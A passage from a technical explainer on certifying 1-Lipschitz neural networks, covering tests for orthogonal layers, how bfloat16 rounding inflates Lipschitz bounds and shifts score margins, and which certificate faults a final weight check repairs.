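Their test feeds small random inputs through the activation, computes its Jacobian and checks that the largest singular value is at most 1.0001. Activations that violate this bound usually fail within three seconds on a laptop. For layers with trainable weights, the test computes the Jacobian before and after ten training steps. A layer or activation can pass and still violate the bound, because the test only checks a random sample of inputs.

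The tests also check for discrepancies between proofs and code, such as the padding mismatch that Boissin and colleagues report for SOC, and for errors caused by small constants that prevent division by zero. These constants are safe if the error makes the certificate more conservative, which is true of the constant in the Cholesky method but not the one in GloRo's code.

Passing these tests does not guarantee that a user's trained layer is orthogonal. The accuracy of most orthogonalisation methods depends on the number of iterations, and can also depend on the learning rate and weight decay. Boissin and colleagues therefore recommend a check fast enough to use at the end of every training run.

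### Training with 16-bit numbers

LipNeXt can be trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. This spacing is coarse compared with the small rotations its optimiser makes. A rotation by 0.03 radians has cos 0.03 = 0.99955 on the diagonal, which bfloat16 rounds to 1. If the program stored the rotation in this format, the matrix would lengthen every vector by about 0.045%, and a thousand such updates would lengthen vectors by 57%.

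The correction that Hu and colleagues apply at the end of each epoch removes this accumulated error. But rounding the corrected matrix to 16 bits again would make it slightly non-orthogonal. If each of the 96 matrices in a 32-block network had a norm of 1.002, the Lipschitz bound would be 1.21, and a certificate that assumed a bound of 1 would overstate the radius by 21%. The actual error depends on which numbers the program stores in 16 bits, since many training systems keep a more precise copy of the weights.

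Rounding also affects the scores. In bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two scores in that range can change the margin by up to 0.0625. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.2 for a certificate at 36/255. With 32-bit numbers, the spacing in this range is about 0.000001. A network trained in 16 bits can be run in 32 bits for certification, as long as the certificate uses the norms of the weights used in that run.

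### What a final check of the weights repairs

Faulty norm estimates during training do not invalidate a certificate if someone recomputes the norms afterwards with a reliable upper bound. Tobler and colleagues therefore consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use. The final check must use the deployed network's weights, and it corrects only some of the faults that can make a certificate wrong.

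| Fault | Does a final check of the weights repair it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration stopped early | Yes, with a bound from above | – |
| Constant added in GloRo's normalisation | Yes | – |
| Numbers too small for the format | Yes, with exact fractions | – |
| Weights only approximately orthogonal | Yes, if the certificate uses the measured norms | – |
| Tied scores certified | No | A strict comparison for every prediction |
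| HouseHolder's missing factor | No | A corrected activation, or √2 in the bound for each one |
| Rounding while the network runs | No | An allowance for rounding error in the margin |

The verified certifier also does not account for rounding while the network runs. Its proof assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest using existing methods for proving bounds on floating-point error.
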